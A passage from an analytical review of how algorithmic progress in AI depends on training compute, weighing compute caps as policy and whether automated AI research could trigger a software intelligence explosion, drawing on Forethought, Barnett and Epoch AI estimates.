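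| 1.09-fold | Scale-invariant changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction | 53 |

In August 2026, Forethought argued that a 3-fold rate is probably too fast for this purpose. Developers have already switched to transformers and corrected the split between parameters and text, and the gains from those changes stop growing when budgets stop growing. If those gains account for most of the past trend, a hard cap would work better than its supporters expected, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

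The last row of the table overstates how long a cap would last, because it leaves out better data and everything that happens after pretraining. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also depends on scale. A model must sometimes succeed at a task before rewards can reinforce the success, and small models level off at much lower performance. If reinforcement learning does depend on scale, a cap would limit its gains too, but Forethought concedes that the evidence isn't conclusive.

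A compute cap might also weaken unevenly, which an average rate of progress doesn't show. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer increased efficiency about 1,300-fold at a fixed budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That equals about six and a half years of progress at 3-fold a year. A cap might stay effective for a decade and then lose most of its effect to one discovery of that size.

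### What new algorithms cost to develop

A compute cap could also slow the discovery of algorithms, since researchers need compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations, and records hardware speed where possible.

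| Innovation | Year | Compute for the reported experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

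Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result, although some needed hundreds of chips.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under each of two strict caps. One limited a researcher's total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and the other limited hardware to eight H100 chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible under either cap. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

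The half of the innovations that would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap are mostly the older ones, and none of the eight from 2024 would have. The compute behind innovations that needed more than a negligible amount grew 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median will reach about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. The result for hardware is weaker still, because Barnett's table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Eleven of the other 13 took more than 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the missing cases include most of the compute-intensive ones.

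Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute used. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' direct test of the new split between parameters and text took only about 2 per cent of their paper's total compute.

### Cheap to find, worth more at scale

Barnett's finding and Forethought's argument that a cap would last longer than expected concern different effects of a cap, though they seem to conflict. Barnett measures how much compute it takes to find an algorithm and counts every innovation equally, however useful it is, while Forethought considers how useful an algorithm is to someone with a fixed compute budget.

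Almost any cap on training runs would have allowed the experiments that led to the transformer. But on the fitted curves, the transformer's gain over the LSTM is only about 60-fold in a run of 10^18 FLOP, compared with 1,300-fold in the larger run. A strict cap would therefore have denied researchers most of the transformer's benefit.

The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would not have blocked any of Barnett's 36 innovations, since even the one that used the most compute took less than half that for all its reported experiments. Researchers would keep finding new methods under such a limit, and the limit would weaken at the rate those methods improve runs of 10^24 FLOP. Evidence on past algorithms suggests this rate is lower than 3-fold a year, but future methods could raise it.

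### Growing compute while holding back algorithms

Forethought also considers the opposite policy, in which training runs keep growing while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. Its example is *AI 2040*, which proposes increasing the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought expects this policy to fail if important algorithms depend on scale, because more compute makes such algorithms easier to notice.

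Suppose an undiscovered method is equivalent to a 3-fold increase in compute at 10^26 FLOP, and its gain grows with scale as fast as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did in small runs. At 10^32 FLOP, it would be equivalent to about a 600-fold increase. If the old method has the LSTM's scaling exponent, the new one would lower the excess loss by about 7 per cent in the smaller run, which a researcher could miss if the old method were better tuned. In the larger run it would lower the excess loss by about 35 per cent, and even a clumsy implementation would stand out. Forethought makes the same point about the transformer, arguing that a badly built one would still easily beat an LSTM in 2026.

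This argument is weaker for scale-invariant improvements, which are no easier to spot in a larger run, although more compute still allows more experiments. Forethought considers the past record moderate evidence that limits on algorithms will fail without limits on compute.

### The software intelligence explosion

Compute would also be fixed, or nearly so, in a software intelligence explosion, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms. Better algorithms make the automated researchers more capable or more numerous, so they find further improvements faster.

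Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If doubling efficiency also doubles the number of automated researchers, each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the last but has 2^r times as many researchers, so it takes 2^(1 − r) times as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last and progress accelerates, while if r is 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long and progress slows down.

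Economists usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports published central estimates from about 0.8 to 4, including 1.89 for language models, and gives a new estimate of 1.07. In the paper's model, an explosion also requires the share of research tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations that vary the inputs over the published ranges. According to the paper, this figure should not be read as the probability of an explosion.

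### How scale dependence could block it

Anson Ho explains in his review for Epoch AI that existing models of an intelligence explosion treat past gains in efficiency as the product of research, or of research and the compute used for experiments. If much of the gain came from training known algorithms with more compute, that part will stop when compute stops growing, and the estimates of r are too high.

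An extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this clear. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capability only while algorithmic quality, A, is below compute, T. Once A reaches T, capability is T², and further algorithmic research does not raise it until T grows. An analyst who assumed that capability always equals A · T would then mistake growth in compute for algorithmic progress, and this apparent progress would stop once compute was fixed.

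The real effect is surely smaller. If algorithmic progress is half as fast at constant compute, as Forethought estimates, r halves, and the 1.89 for language models falls to about 0.95, just below the threshold. But that halving is an average over a period that includes the arrival of the transformer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a sixth of the weight in its efficiency estimate to Gundlach and colleagues' scale-invariant gains, which grew at only about 0.09 log points a year. Dividing that rate by the 0.86 growth rate for research staff in *Efficiency vs Capability* gives an r of about 0.1. Using only the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues gives 1.15. The 0.1 is too low because it leaves out data and any new architecture, and the 1.15 is too high if scaling produced much of the trend.

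A separate calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also depends on how fast efficiency would grow at fixed compute. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The paper roughly estimates the actual gain at 9 per cent, based on a 4-fold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over a 16-point rise. Even that speed-up is exaggerated, according to the paper. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that efficiency grows 3-fold a year. If it grew only 1.5-fold at fixed compute, the threshold would rise to about 42 per cent.

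Compute for experiments could be a further bottleneck. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. The compute in Barnett's published experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, compared with 4- to 5-fold for the largest runs. This is weak evidence that an explosion is possible, because his totals leave out most of the testing at scale.

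### Reasons it might happen anyway

Algorithmic progress may be faster than the models assume. Using Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold would make the estimated r 2.1 times as high, enough to cancel the halving from scale dependence. However, the 10-fold figure may include gains from growing compute, so the two corrections could overlap.

Better data might also improve AI without more compute. Ho suggests that automated researchers could make rapid progress just by building better reinforcement-learning environments, although gains from data could depend on scale too.

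Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were preparing for large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that fixed compute would redirect research towards methods that work at the existing scale. Barnett similarly expects researchers under a strict cap to look for innovations that need less compute. If they succeeded, a cap would lose its effect faster than past progress at constant compute suggests.

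Ho doubts that such methods are easy to find, since human researchers would probably have found them already, but he accepts that a large population of very capable AI researchers might do better. In his Epoch AI review, he leans against an explosion because he expects strong compute bottlenecks. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year.

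### Could data be the bottleneck instead?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that a data shortage will slow an explosion but not stop it. More data is not essential, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Better data is harder to produce. Developers now improve data largely by drawing on human expertise, for instance by paying specialists to demonstrate their work. Once AI systems surpass those specialists, they must create better examples themselves. A related problem is that nobody will have written anything about a method that an AI system has just invented, whereas today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs.

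Forethought argues that these two problems slow every step by about the same proportion, so even if each step takes 50 per cent longer, it can still be shorter than the one before. It would be surprised if the two together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The argument fails if the handicap grows. If human-made data contributed a steady share of past efficiency growth, losing it would reduce r itself, just as losing scale-dependent gains would. Forethought accepts this reasoning for compute and says that scale-dependent algorithms "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

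### Would larger budgets open up new algorithms?

The case against an explosion depends on extrapolating from the past rate of progress at constant compute. Forethought's August analysis gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful, the number found at past levels is weak evidence of how many there are at the next. An explosion that began with runs of 10^32 FLOP might produce many algorithms that do not help at 10^27.

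*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the possibility that an innovation could make capability rise faster with compute. Such an innovation would do more for automated researchers who started with larger training runs, but the paper's main estimates leave out innovations of this kind.
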